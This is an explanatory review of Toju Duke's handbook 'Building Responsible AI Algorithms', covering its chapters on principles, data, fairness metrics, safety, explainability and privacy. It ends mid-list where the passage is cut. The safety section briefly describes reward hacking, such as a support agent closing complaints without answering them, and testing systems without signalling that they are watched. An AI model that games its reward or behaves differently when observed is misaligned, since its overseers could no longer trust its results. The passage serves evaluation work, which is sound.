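# Toju Duke's "Building Responsible AI Algorithms" (2023): its framework and reception

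## What the book is, whom it is for and how it begins

*Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (2023) is a handbook by Toju Duke, a former programme manager for responsible AI at Google, on building machine-learning systems that do not harm the people they affect. Apress, an imprint of Springer Nature, published it on 17 August 2023. It has 190 pages and five illustrations.

Responsible AI is the practice of building and running AI systems so that the people in charge find foreseeable harms, reduce them and answer for the ones that remain. Not everyone agrees on a single definition, according to the textbook chapter *Responsible AI*. In an interview in European Business Magazine's *Championing Responsible AI*, Duke defines it as "the implementation and the practical side of ethical AI". On this view, responsible AI is the work of achieving ethical AI's aim that systems should benefit people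 and not hurt them.

Machine-learning software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The machine-learning life cycle is the series of stages such software goes through. If a company wants a model to shortlist job applicants, for example, its staff decide what counts as a good applicant, gather past applications, train the model on them, test it, put it to use, monitor it and eventually retire it. Harm can enter at any of these stages. The University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it’s built responsibly* summarises a 2023 lecture in which Duke used the example of Amazon's recruitment tool, which learned from data mostly about men and showed a bias against women.

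Apress promises guidance for each stage "from problem definition to deployment". The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a longer cycle that continues through operation and monitoring to retirement, with teams often repeating earlier stages. Duke's book also touches on what follows deployment, since chapter 7 has a heading on monitoring plans.

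### Duke's route to the book

Duke came to AI through advertising. She earned a degree in sociology and political science in Nigeria, worked for a non-profit there, and moved to the UK for a master's degree and a first job in marketing. According to the speaker agency Great British Speakers, she joined Google in 2013 as a specialist in its advertising products. She later became product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

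Around 2021 Duke told Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, how she had moved into responsible AI. Stories of people wrongly accused because of facial recognition had alarmed her, and volunteering with the non-profit Women in AI gave her the confidence to approach Google's responsible-AI team. She joined the team for a fifth of her time, then full time on a six-month assignment. According to later biographies, such as *Author, speaker, advisor and founder of Diverse AI*, she spent three of her ten years at Google on responsible AI. In Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), Duke herself said two years. The difference may be because she started part time.

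Duke had already left Google when that interview appeared, ten days before the book, so the publisher's author note, which still places her there, was out of date on publication day. The note also misnames her non-profit, Diverse AI, as "Diverse in AI". The organisation supports under-represented groups in AI. Duke has also founded a company, Bedrock AI, and Speakers Associates credits her with a second book, written with Paolo Giudici.

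### Readers, and the order of the chapters

Apress names three kinds of reader: practitioners who want to build fair and transparent models, people who want to recognise the missteps that lead to unintended harm, and policymakers drafting rules on automated decisions. The publisher promises that they will learn to document datasets, measure fairness, identify the risks of a given task, run safety evaluations, make models transparent and write an organisation's principles. That is a lot to cover in 190 pages, especially for groups with different needs. An engineer, for example, needs the formula for a fairness metric, while a policymaker needs to know what the metric does not measure.

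Anyone without a copy or a subscription can read the publisher's description, the opening lines of chapters 1 and 2, and a contents list with subheadings for almost all of the first nine chapters. These settle what the book covers and in what order. They do not settle how Duke argues each point, and on that the best open evidence is what she has said in interviews and talks. Read as a list of jobs for a team, the ten chapters look like this:

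| Part | Chapter | The team's task |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 1. Responsibility | Agree who answers for what, and how to review failures |
| | 2. AI Principles | Write down what the organisation will and will not build |
| | 3. Data | Gather, label and document the data |
| Implementation | 4. Fairness | Choose a definition of fairness and measure against it |
| | 5. Safety | List possible harms and test for them |
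| | 6. Human-in-the-Loop | Decide where people label, check or correct |
| | 7. Explainability | Document the model and make its outputs understandable |
| | 8. Privacy | Protect the people whose data trained the model |
| | 9. Robustness | Keep the model working on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Ethical considerations | 10. Ethics of AI and ML | Weigh the costs to workers and the climate |

The framework in the subtitle of Duke's book is the sequence of chapters itself, and the published book has no framework chapter. When Future Medicine asked her about responsible-AI frameworks, she went through ten areas that match the ten chapters in order. Some booksellers, including Lehmanns in Germany, still show an advance version of the contents in which chapter 4 is titled "Responsible AI Framework", "Transparency" appears in place of explainability, and privacy shares a chapter with robustness.

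The missing chapter would have been the natural place to explain how the parts fit together, for example what a team should do when two goals conflict. Duke does address at least one such conflict in chapter 8, under a heading on trade-offs between fairness and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what a computation reveals about any one person).

### Responsibility before principles

The opening chapter, *Responsibility*, starts with the everyday meaning of being responsible, which is carrying out a duty or job "that you're charged with". According to the contents list, the chapter then covers "Avoiding the Blame Game" and "Being Accountable", followed by toxicity, fairness, privacy and safety. All of these last four topics except toxicity have full chapters later in the book.

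The two headings on blame and accountability are in slight tension. Duke told Future Medicine that an organisation needs a "blameless post-mortem culture", in which staff reviewing something that has gone wrong can describe their own mistakes without fear of punishment. The reasoning is that engineers who expect punishment hide errors, and hidden errors happen again. But someone still has to answer to the person the system harmed. An organisation can meet both needs if it decides beforehand who is responsible for each system. Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre takes this approach in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which calls for a specific accountable person for every AI system in use and, separately, a process to investigate incidents and learn from them. The accountable person has to ensure that the review happens and that the repair follows, whoever made the mistake.

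In the same interview, Duke calls responsibility "the first step" towards a framework and then, in the next item, also puts defining principles first. The order matters less than having both, because a principle has no effect on a product unless someone is responsible for it.

### Three sets of principles

AI principles are an organisation's written commitments on how it will and will not build or use AI. Duke opens the second chapter, *AI Principles*, by saying that any organisation developing AI should base its systems on a set of these principles. She draws on three models: Google's principles from 2018, and the OECD's and the Australian government's from 2019.

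| | Google (2018) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Seven objectives and four excluded kinds of application | Five principles, with five recommendations for governments | Eight voluntary principles |
| Fairness | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | One of several human rights and democratic values | Inclusive and accessible systems, no unfair discrimination |
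| Challenging a decision | "Appropriate opportunities" for feedback, explanation and appeal | Information that lets people challenge an output | A timely process for challenge, as a principle of its own |
| Excluded uses | Weapons, some surveillance, and two broader categories | None | None |

The sets of principles agree on most themes, which makes it easy for a new organisation to borrow from them, but they differ in who makes the commitment. Google committed itself to its principles, which it described as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. The OECD's recommendation addresses governments as well as developers and is not legally binding, though 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by the time of *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the 2024 revision. The OECD also avoids the word "ethics", reasoning that values vary between cultures, while Duke and the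 Australian government use it freely.

The last row of the table matters most for Duke's purpose. She told Future Medicine that principles help an organisation define which applications it will work on "versus applications they should avoid". Of the three models, only Google's listed things to avoid, and some of its exclusions were qualified. Google excluded surveillance only where it violated "internationally accepted norms", and it could proceed with technologies likely to cause overall harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Still, an employee could use the list to check whether a proposed weapons project was allowed.

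Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025, a change Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The replacement, Google's *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It keeps human oversight, the avoidance of unfair bias and the test that benefits should substantially outweigh risks, but drops the promises of explanation and appeal. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google executives Richardson and King (2026) called the principles "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions.

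The other two models have also changed. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and in May 2024 it added material on misinformation, environmental sustainability and people's ability to override, repair or shut down a harmful system. In October 2025 the Australian government published the *Guidance for AI adoption*, six practices that it describes as an evolution of the eight principles. A team that uses chapter 2 as a source of model principles will therefore need to look up the current texts. Since Google's revision, none of the three gives an example of the exclusions that Duke wants principles to contain, so Google's 2018 text is still worth reading.

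### From a principle to a test

Principles this general do not tell an engineer what to do in practice. Apress promises help with writing principles and guidelines, but the headings of chapter 2 are organized by theme, and none mentions a step for turning a principle into a test. The Australian texts show how a team could do this.

Take the Australian principle of contestability. When a system "significantly impacts" someone, there should be a "timely process" for challenging its use or its outcome. A team could argue for weeks about "significantly" and "timely". The 2025 guidance is more concrete: set up channels for challenging decisions, match their strength to the seriousness of the impact, and make sure that the organisation can put things right. For the company with the shortlisting model, the requirement might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

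- Recruiters tell every rejected applicant that software ranked the application, and how to ask for a review.
- A recruiter with the power to reverse the decision replies within ten working days and gives the main reasons.
- The head of recruitment owns the process.
- Before launch, the team files 20 trial challenges, five of them for strong applications that it has deliberately made the system reject. The system goes live only if all 20 get a reply in time and the recruiter reinstates all five.

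The team can now pass or fail the test, which was impossible with the original sentence. But the test shows only that the channel works for people who complain, and most rejected applicants never will. The team could also have a recruiter reread 50 randomly chosen rejections each month. If 5% of all rejections are mistakes, and the recruiter recognises every mistake, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only 1% are mistakes, the chance falls to about 40%, and the company needs a larger sample or several months of results.

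The OECD has since taken a similar approach in its due diligence guidance of February 2026, which turns the principles into six steps for companies. The last step is to remedy harm or cooperate in remedying it. The OECD notes that existing risk frameworks cover remedies less thoroughly.

### The framework before and around the book

Duke had presented a smaller framework in a talk to software developers, *A walkthrough on Responsible AI Frameworks and Case Studies*. The outline gives about nine minutes to cases of harm and eight to the framework, which has four techniques:

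- data audits, which check what a dataset contains before anyone trains on it;
- adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs;
- human-in-the-loop processes, in which people label, check or correct at set points;
- safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful content.

An engineering team can do all four without asking anyone's permission. The outline has no heading for principles, privacy or explainability. The larger change is that the book keeps the engineering but covers the organisation first. A safety classifier can block a harmful answer, but a company needs other ways to decide whether to build the product at all.

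In the European Business Magazine interview, Duke stressed that the problems depend on the use and the type of model, and that computer vision, language models and robotics raise different ones. The book's fixed sequence of ten chapters can therefore only be a starting point for identifying them. In the Birmingham lecture, Duke said people often ask her how to convince a manager to do responsible AI. One answer is the cases she had presented, whose consequences range from lawsuits and brand damage to deaths. These cases are good evidence that careless systems do harm, but weaker evidence that her framework would have prevented it. When Future Medicine asked her for the best uses of responsible AI in healthcare, she replied that she knew of none.

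Chapter 10, on ethics, is the hardest to describe because the library record that lists the subheadings breaks off in chapter 9. In her summary for Future Medicine, Duke said the chapter's two main subjects are the energy that large models consume and the treatment of data workers, who label training data, often for very low pay. She said most of these workers suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder after too much exposure to toxic content, but gave no figure or source for this claim.

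The book leaves labellers' pay and working conditions and energy use until chapter 10, near the end, which is awkward for anyone who follows the chapters as steps. A company settles its labellers' pay and conditions when it commissions the labelling, which is covered in chapter 3, and it commits to much of its energy use when it chooses how large a model to train. A team would do better to read chapter 10 before it starts on the data.

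## Preparing the data, choosing raters and measuring fairness

Duke covers bias in three chapters: chapter 3 on data, chapter 6 on the people who label and check it, and chapter 4 on fairness. For a team, these are all part of the same job, because measuring fairness often depends on the labels. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups. Many of these metrics count the model's mistakes by comparing its output with the labels, so wrong labels make the metric misleading.

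### The dataset that MIT withdrew

Chapter 3 opens with the dataset "80 Million Tiny Images". According to the chapter's first lines on O'Reilly's online library, MIT built it in 2006 from nouns in WordNet, a large database of words. The makers collected pictures for each noun from search engines and stored them at 32 by 32 pixels. Other researchers used the dataset to train software to recognise objects.

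Nobody had removed the slurs from the word list for 80 Million Tiny Images, and Prabhu and Birhane (2020) showed in *Large Datasets* that the dataset used them as categories for photographs of people. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* put the number of images under one racial slur at nearly 2,000. The dataset's makers had written in their paper that 23% of the images contained people, which is about 18 million images, and Prabhu and Birhane count none of these as consensual.

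In mid-2020 the makers took the dataset offline, apologised and asked everyone to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they said they had not cleaned the collection instead because it had too many pictures, which were too small for people to recognise reliably, so manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. At one second per picture, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 11 years to check them all. But reading the names of the dataset's roughly 76,000 categories at five seconds each would have taken less than three weeks, and would have caught the slurs before anyone downloaded a picture.

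Other datasets had the same problem because they also took their categories from WordNet. One was ImageNet, the collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. Its curators later concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories for people should stay. Many of the rejected categories were things that a photograph cannot show, rather than insults. Prabhu and Birhane found "orphan" and "bad person" still in use in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent.

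Chapter 3 has headings on curation (deciding what goes into a dataset) and filtering (taking things out afterwards). Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Algorithmic Bias* notes that crude filtering can disproportionately remove text from and about minority groups, such as discussions of sexual health in LGBTQI+ communities. A team should therefore read a sample of what the filter removed as well as what it left. It should also check consent separately from copyright. Prabhu and Birhane point out that a Creative Commons licence lets others reuse a photograph but doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its use as training data.

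### What data cards and model cards can expose

A data card is a structured summary of a dataset's origin, contents, intended uses and limits. The template in Google's *The Data Cards Playbook* has fields for who made and paid for the dataset, how they collected it, what they left out, and which uses are unsuitable. It separates sensitive information that the makers meant to collect from sensitive information that someone could infer anyway. Another field covers known correlations, and the company with the shortlisting model would record there that membership of a women's sports club reveals an applicant's gender.

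*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) observes that labels can also change as social norms do, so the template's fields for maintenance and the next planned update are worth filling in.

A model card is a short document stating a model's intended uses, its test results (by group where relevant) and its limits. It can expose mistakes that a data card misses because they aren't visible in the data alone. Suppose that 90% of the faces in a test set belong to lighter-skinned people, and that a model is right on 98% of those faces but only 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, which hides the problem unless the card gives results by group. A statement of intended uses can also stop another department from deciding promotions with a model meant for ranking job applicants.

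Both documents are useful only if someone acts on them. Google's template allows "Unknown" as an answer to several questions, and Tiny Images' creators had disclosed the 23% figure themselves years before they withdrew the dataset. A card is more useful if a named person has to approve it and can stop the release.

### Who should label the data

A rater is a person who labels data or judges a model's output. In the lines that O'Reilly shows, Chapter 6 starts from the view that human involvement can avoid some of the dangers of AI. Its main example is toxic online comments, with a case study on rater diversity at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The case study's headings include "Task Design" and "Measures". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two headings in the same order for a study at Google and Jigsaw, so Duke is almost certainly describing that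 research.

The study tested whether people who belong to a group rate comments differently from people who do not. A contractor recruited three pools of English-speaking raters in the US, aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, which gave 382,500 sets of ratings.

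On average, the pools gave similar ratings. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools showed no statistically significant difference in toxicity ratings. The pools differed most on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.71 times those of African American raters. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to rate a comment as an insult.

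The averages do not show the disagreements over individual comments, which went in both directions. On more than 12% of comments, each specialised pool's mean toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. The reverse happened with a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour.

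Goyal and colleagues then trained one model on each pool's labels and scored each model by how likely it was to rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's model did best with 0.792, against 0.746 for the control pool's and 0.709 for the African American pool's. On ordinary news comments the order reversed, with 0.914 for the African American pool's model, 0.903 for the control pool's and 0.869 for the LGBTQ pool's. They conclude that a small dataset from specialised raters can beat a larger one from random raters. Jigsaw's existing detector, Perspective, did score only 0.664 on HateCheck, but the control pool's model also beat it, so the raters' identity cannot explain the whole difference.

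The study also had no second control pool, so it cannot separate the effect of identity from the ordinary disagreement that arises between any two sets of five people. It covers two identities in one country and nobody over 35. With so many ratings, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance test.

The evidence is still good enough to justify changing how a team hires raters. Goyal and colleagues recommend specialised raters for comments that refer to an identity, which is cheaper than having every pool rate every comment. Raters from one minority group cannot stand in for raters from another. The model trained on African American raters' labels handled the word "muslim" better than the control model did, but handled "gay" and "queer" worse.

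Combining the labels needs as much care as collecting them. Suppose all five LGBTQ raters call a comment targeting LGBTQ people toxic, and the ten other raters do not. A majority vote would label it harmless, and the ratings from the targeted group would have no effect. The team should keep every rating, record which pool it came from, and decide before training whose view counts for which comments. The study offers no rule for settling such conflicts.

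Recruiting by identity also creates sensitive data about the raters. In this study, the contractor kept the personal details and passed on only pseudonymised ratings. The researchers arranged for raters to be told how the study would use their identity, and aimed to limit likely toxic comments to 30% of the total.

### Six sources of bias in a recruiting tool

Chapter 4 begins with the Amazon recruiting tool that the Birmingham lecture also discusses. According to the account on O'Reilly, Amazon trained the tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and scrapped it in 2018. Whether adding more applications from women would fix the tool's bias against them depends on where the bias came from.

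*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two imaginary colleagues to show that adding data doesn't always fix a biased model. One improves a smile detector that misses women's smiles by adding more pictures of women. The other adds more women's applications to the data for a hiring model that underrates women, but nothing changes. The model had learned from people's ratings of past candidates, and the added ratings came from the same people and carried the same prejudice.

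The six types of bias in Duke's chapter have the same names and order as those in this paper. They follow the original version, since the 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, has seven. The table applies the six types to a recruiting tool. Amazon's mostly male data is an example of the first two, and the other rows describe what could go wrong in any such tool.

| Type of bias | How it arises | In a recruiting tool |
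|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data reflects an unfair world | Men held most of the technical jobs |
| Representation | The data has too few examples of some people | Few women's applications to learn from |
| Measurement | A recorded quantity is a poor substitute for the real one | "A recruiter liked this person" replaces "this person would do the job well" |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups that differ | A career gap means different things for different applicants, and the model treats all gaps alike |
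| Evaluation | The test data or test score is unsuitable | The team tests on old applications, again mostly from men |
| Deployment | People use the output in ways the designers did not plan for | Recruiters read only the top five names on a list meant as an aid |

Chapter 4 presents its definitions of fairness before these sources of bias. A team would do better to start with the sources of bias, because measurement bias can make a fairness metric misleading. If the data counts applicants as "qualified" when a recruiter liked them, a model can pass a test of equal treatment for qualified applicants while copying the recruiter's preferences exactly.

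### One shortlist and ten definitions

Suppose for now that the labels are right. A company's model screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% |
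| Share of all applicants selected | 45% | 24% |
| Precision (share of selected applicants who are qualified) | 89% | 67% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 85% | 88% |

Whether the model is fair depends on the measure. It selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people. Yet members of group A are almost twice as likely to be selected as members of group B, and selected members of group B are three times as likely to be unqualified as those of group A. A model card that reported only accuracy would make the model appear to work slightly better for group B.

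The ten definitions in Duke's chapter match, in name and order, those in the survey by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*. Applied to the shortlist, they give different verdicts:

| Definition | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Equal selection rates among the qualified, and among the unqualified | Holds |
| Equal opportunity | Equal selection rates among the qualified | Holds |
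| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates among all applicants | Fails |
| Fairness through awareness | Similar people get similar results | Needs a measure of similarity |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model does not explicitly use group membership | Depends on the inputs |
| Treatment equality | Equal ratio of wrong rejections to wrong selections | Fails (2 against 0.5) |
| Test fairness | The same score means the same chance of being qualified | Fails, if selection is the score |
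| Counterfactual fairness | The result would be the same had the person belonged to the other group | Needs a causal model |
| Fairness in relational domains | The assessment also considers people's social and organisational connections | Needs data on connections |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who share a legitimate factor | Holds if the factor is being qualified |

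Fairness through unawareness is the easiest kind of fairness to achieve and one of the weakest. The textbook chapter *Fairness* warns that models can infer a missing attribute from others, such as gender from "cheerleading" or social class from "sailing team" on an application.

### Why the definitions conflict

The groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of applicants who are qualified. Call it *p*. Let *t* be the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. Then

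selection rate = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Equalized odds makes *t* and *f* the same for both groups, so the selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in base rates, which here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, and a model with *t* equal to *f* is no better than random selection.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Among selected applicants, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people is (*t*/*f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 8 to 1 in group A and 2 to 1 in group B. With different base rates, equalized odds and equal precision can both hold only if the model selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones. No useful model can therefore meet all three aims when base rates differ. Rudzicz teaches this as the impossibility result in *M57*, a module of a data-science course.

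Forcing the model to meet one aim worsens its results on others. To reach demographic parity by selecting 45 people from group B, the company must take at least 25 unqualified applicants, since only 20 are qualified. If it instead selects only 24 people from group A, it must reject at least 26 of the 50 qualified people there. To match group A's precision while keeping all 16 qualified people selected from group B, the model could select only 2 unqualified applicants from group B. Unqualified applicants would then have a 10% chance of being selected in group A and a 2.5% chance in group B.

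### Choosing what to measure

Equalized odds suits an employer who believes that only qualifications should count, if the employer has measured them properly. Demographic parity doesn't use the qualification label, so it is a useful check when the label is suspect or when the employer wants to make up for unequal starting positions. But an employer could meet it by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other. Equal precision protects selected people from group B against a manager's suspicion that they are less able, but does nothing for qualified people whom the model rejected.

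Choosing a fairness measure takes more than a list of definitions. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, argues that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that choosing a test takes moral reasoning and knowledge of the field. Mehrabi and colleagues also advise considering the context, and report research in which meeting a fairness definition harmed the disadvantaged group over time. After its definitions and types of bias, Duke's chapter 4 has headings on measuring fairness and on tools, but none on how to choose a measure.

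For the shortlist, a wrongly rejected applicant loses the chance of a job, whereas a wrong selection only wastes an interview. That favours equal opportunity as the main target, with selection rates and precision reported beside it so that managers can see what they are giving up. The team also needs a large enough sample, because a finding of equal treatment is weak evidence when it is based on few people. The 80% figure for group B comes from 20 qualified applicants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

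### Fairness in language models

The ten definitions apply to decisions or predictions, and some, such as equalized odds, also need correct answers to compare these with. They still work well if a company uses a language model to accept or reject applications, because the team can count results by group. They fit poorly if the model writes job advertisements or references. The harm there is often what Suresh and Guttag call representational, such as repeating a stereotype, and there are no rejections for the team to count. How generative AI encodes bias remains underexplored, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

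A team can borrow the idea behind counterfactual fairness by giving the model the same application twice, changing only the name, and comparing the results. The test needs many applications. If the true selection rates were 45% and 40%, comparing 100 applications per name would usually miss the difference, while comparing 1,000 would reveal it more often than not. The test also misses bias that works through anything other than the name, such as schools or hobbies.

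Identical output is not always the right goal either. *Fairness* notes that a patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis, so a model that always gave men and women the same medical advice would sometimes be wrong. The team has to decide which differences in output are justified before it counts them.

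## Testing for harm, explaining the model, protecting privacy and making it robust

Fairness metrics count decisions, so they miss harms such as a chatbot leaking someone's address or helping a fraudster. Chapter 5, *Safety*, covers this wider range of harms. Duke (2023) starts from people's wish not to be in danger, "whether it's physically, emotionally, or mentally", and then sorts the dangers by situation and by type of harm.

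### Three situations and six classes of harm

The names of the three situations match those in a blog post by the AI company Faculty, *What is AI Safety?* (2019), which explains them as follows:

- **Autonomous learning with benign intent.** The makers mean well, but the system keeps learning while in use, so they cannot be sure how it will behave.
- **Human controlled with benign intent.** A team trains a model, freezes it and puts it to use, as with the shortlisting model. It can still be biased, leak private data or fail on unfamiliar inputs.
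- **Human controlled with malicious intent.** Someone uses AI to do harm, for example through mass surveillance or faked voices.

Faculty calls these "quadrants", although there are only three. The fourth would be a system that learns by itself and is built to do harm.

Duke's six classes of harm have the same names and order as the six risk areas in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. She follows this version rather than the earlier *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), whose list ends with "Automation, access, and environmental harms". The table applies the classes to an imaginary chatbot that answers job applicants' questions.

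| Class | What it includes | Example in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes, offensive language, worse performance in some languages | Its answers are less accurate in Polish than in English |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information or correctly inferring it | It reveals another applicant's salary |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading statements, with no bad intent from the user | It gives the wrong closing date |
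| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation, help with cyberattacks | It writes a fake job offer for a fraudster |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-like behaviour that makes people rely on a system too much | An applicant takes it for a recruiter and resigns on its advice |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Energy use, unequal access to the benefits | Applicants with poor internet access get no help |

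The list is a good start for a language model but not for every kind of AI. Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss risks from models that combine language with vision or robotics, so a team building a warehouse robot would have to add physical injury. They also leave out harm from training, such as the working conditions of data labellers, which Duke covers in chapter 10.

### A test with a pass mark

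A class such as "discrimination" is too broad to test directly. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, warn that turning a list of expected harms into a rigorous benchmark is not straightforward. It is easier to pick one specific risk. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The company could test its chatbot for the same fault:

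1. Staff write 300 ordinary requests about a Muslim applicant, such as a request to summarise a CV, and make copies that mention other religions.
2. Two raters read every answer and mark any that links the applicant with violence. They also mark whether the answer is useful.
3. The chatbot passes if none of the 300 answers about Muslim applicants makes the link, and if at least 95% of the answers for each religion are useful.

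A fault as common as GPT-3's would almost certainly show up within 20 requests. With 300 requests, the team has a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs 1% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the fault occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance is only 26%, and a chatbot that gives 10,000 such answers a month would produce about ten bad ones. If the test finds no fault, the fault is probably rare but may still exist.

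Raters mark answers for usefulness because a typical failure is to remove offensive answers by filtering so heavily that the chatbot will not discuss Islam at all. The test can still miss stereotypes that, as Weidinger and colleagues note, are visible only across many answers. A single profile of a female nurse is unremarkable, so raters who mark answers one at a time would not notice if all the nurses in 300 profiles were women.

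### Harm to people and unintended goals

Many researchers use "AI safety" for a different concern, that an advanced system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop it. The LessWrong post *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, by a researcher who worries about human extinction, says the term caught on around 2015 as a way to make that worry respectable by adding everyday problems such as car crashes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that defining the field as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is in tension with how many safety researchers talk.

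Duke's chapter fits the simple view. None of its harm classes covers a system with the wrong goal, and Weidinger and colleagues refer readers to other work on that subject. The closest match is autonomous learning with benign intent. Faculty's examples of this include systems that "hack their reward functions", meaning they score well without doing the job. For instance, a support agent rewarded for closing complaints might close them without answering them.

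The two concerns need different tests. Raters can spot a slur by reading the answer, but the records show a wrongly closed complaint as a success. To catch that, the team has to set up a task in which cheating is possible, check what the system actually did, and repeat the test with no sign to the system that it is being watched.

Such tests matter more in 2026 than when the book came out. Language models now often work as agents that run code and complete long tasks, so developers test their actions as well as their text. In November 2023, three months after the book's publication, the UK government also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Chapter 5 gives teams a reasonable list of harmful outputs, but they would need other guidance on testing agents.

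### Explaining one decision

When a test or a complaint reveals a bad result, the team needs to know what caused it. In *Explainability*, Duke (2023) describes how AI moved from logical rules to neural networks. A person can read rules, but a network may contain millions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

A textbook chapter, also called *Explainability*, illustrates a full explanation with a simple scorecard that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. A 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets one point, which is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts no new arrest. Anyone can check the sum and see that the prediction would change if the woman were 23 or had 11 earlier arrests.

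For a model that nobody can read, software has to estimate the influences, often by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. Suppose that the shortlisting model gives the average applicant 50 points out of 100 and gives one rejected applicant 38. An explanation tool might return this:

| Input | Estimated effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Six years' experience | +6 |
| University degree | +2 |
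| Two-year career gap | −13 |
| Member of a parents' association | −7 |
| **Total** | **−12** |

The result is worth investigating because career gaps and parents' associations may both be indirect signs of gender. The next step is to remove the gap from the application, rerun the real model and see whether the score rises by about 13 points.

That check is worth doing because explanations can mislead. For example, a model might select anyone with either a degree or five years' experience. If an applicant has both, removing either one alone doesn't change the result. A tool that changes one input at a time would report that neither matters, although together they decide the result.

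Another method is to train a simple model to imitate the complicated one and then examine that one. *Explainability* warns that the imitation might use a person's sex even if the original does not, because other inputs are related to sex. This can happen even when the two models' outputs match closely. If a simple model imitates the original very accurately, the company should ask why it doesn't use the simple one.

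Even a correct explanation covers only how the model used its inputs, not whether the decision was right or whether a career gap should count against anyone.

### Accountability in four parts

Chapter 7 also covers data cards and model cards, but these describe a dataset or model in general, so a rejected applicant cannot learn from them what went wrong. The chapter then covers accountability under four headings: governance structures, data, performance goals and metrics, and monitoring plans. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the same four themes in the same order in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That publication is very likely Duke's source, though the match is less conclusive than the one with Weidinger and colleagues because the words are common.

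GAO divides the themes into 31 practices and gives auditors questions to ask about each. For the shortlisting model, a few of them might become:

- **Governance:** the head of recruitment has written authority to switch the model off.
- **Data:** the team records where the old applications came from and tests them for bias.
- **Performance:** the team fixes its measures before it sees the results.
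- **Monitoring:** if the share of applicants selected in any week falls outside 20% to 30%, someone investigates.

The monitoring example follows GAO's advice to decide in advance how much change is acceptable. Without a limit, a team can watch results drift for months without knowing when to act. GAO's approach also partly makes up for the weakness of explanation tools, because an auditor can check error rates and records without knowing how the model reached each decision.

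### Training a model without collecting the data

Chapter 8 covers two methods of protecting privacy. One is federated learning, in which, as the online handbook The Turing Way explains, users' data never leaves their own devices. Training a keyboard app to predict the next word would go like this:

1. A central server sends the current model to a small group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on the messages stored there.
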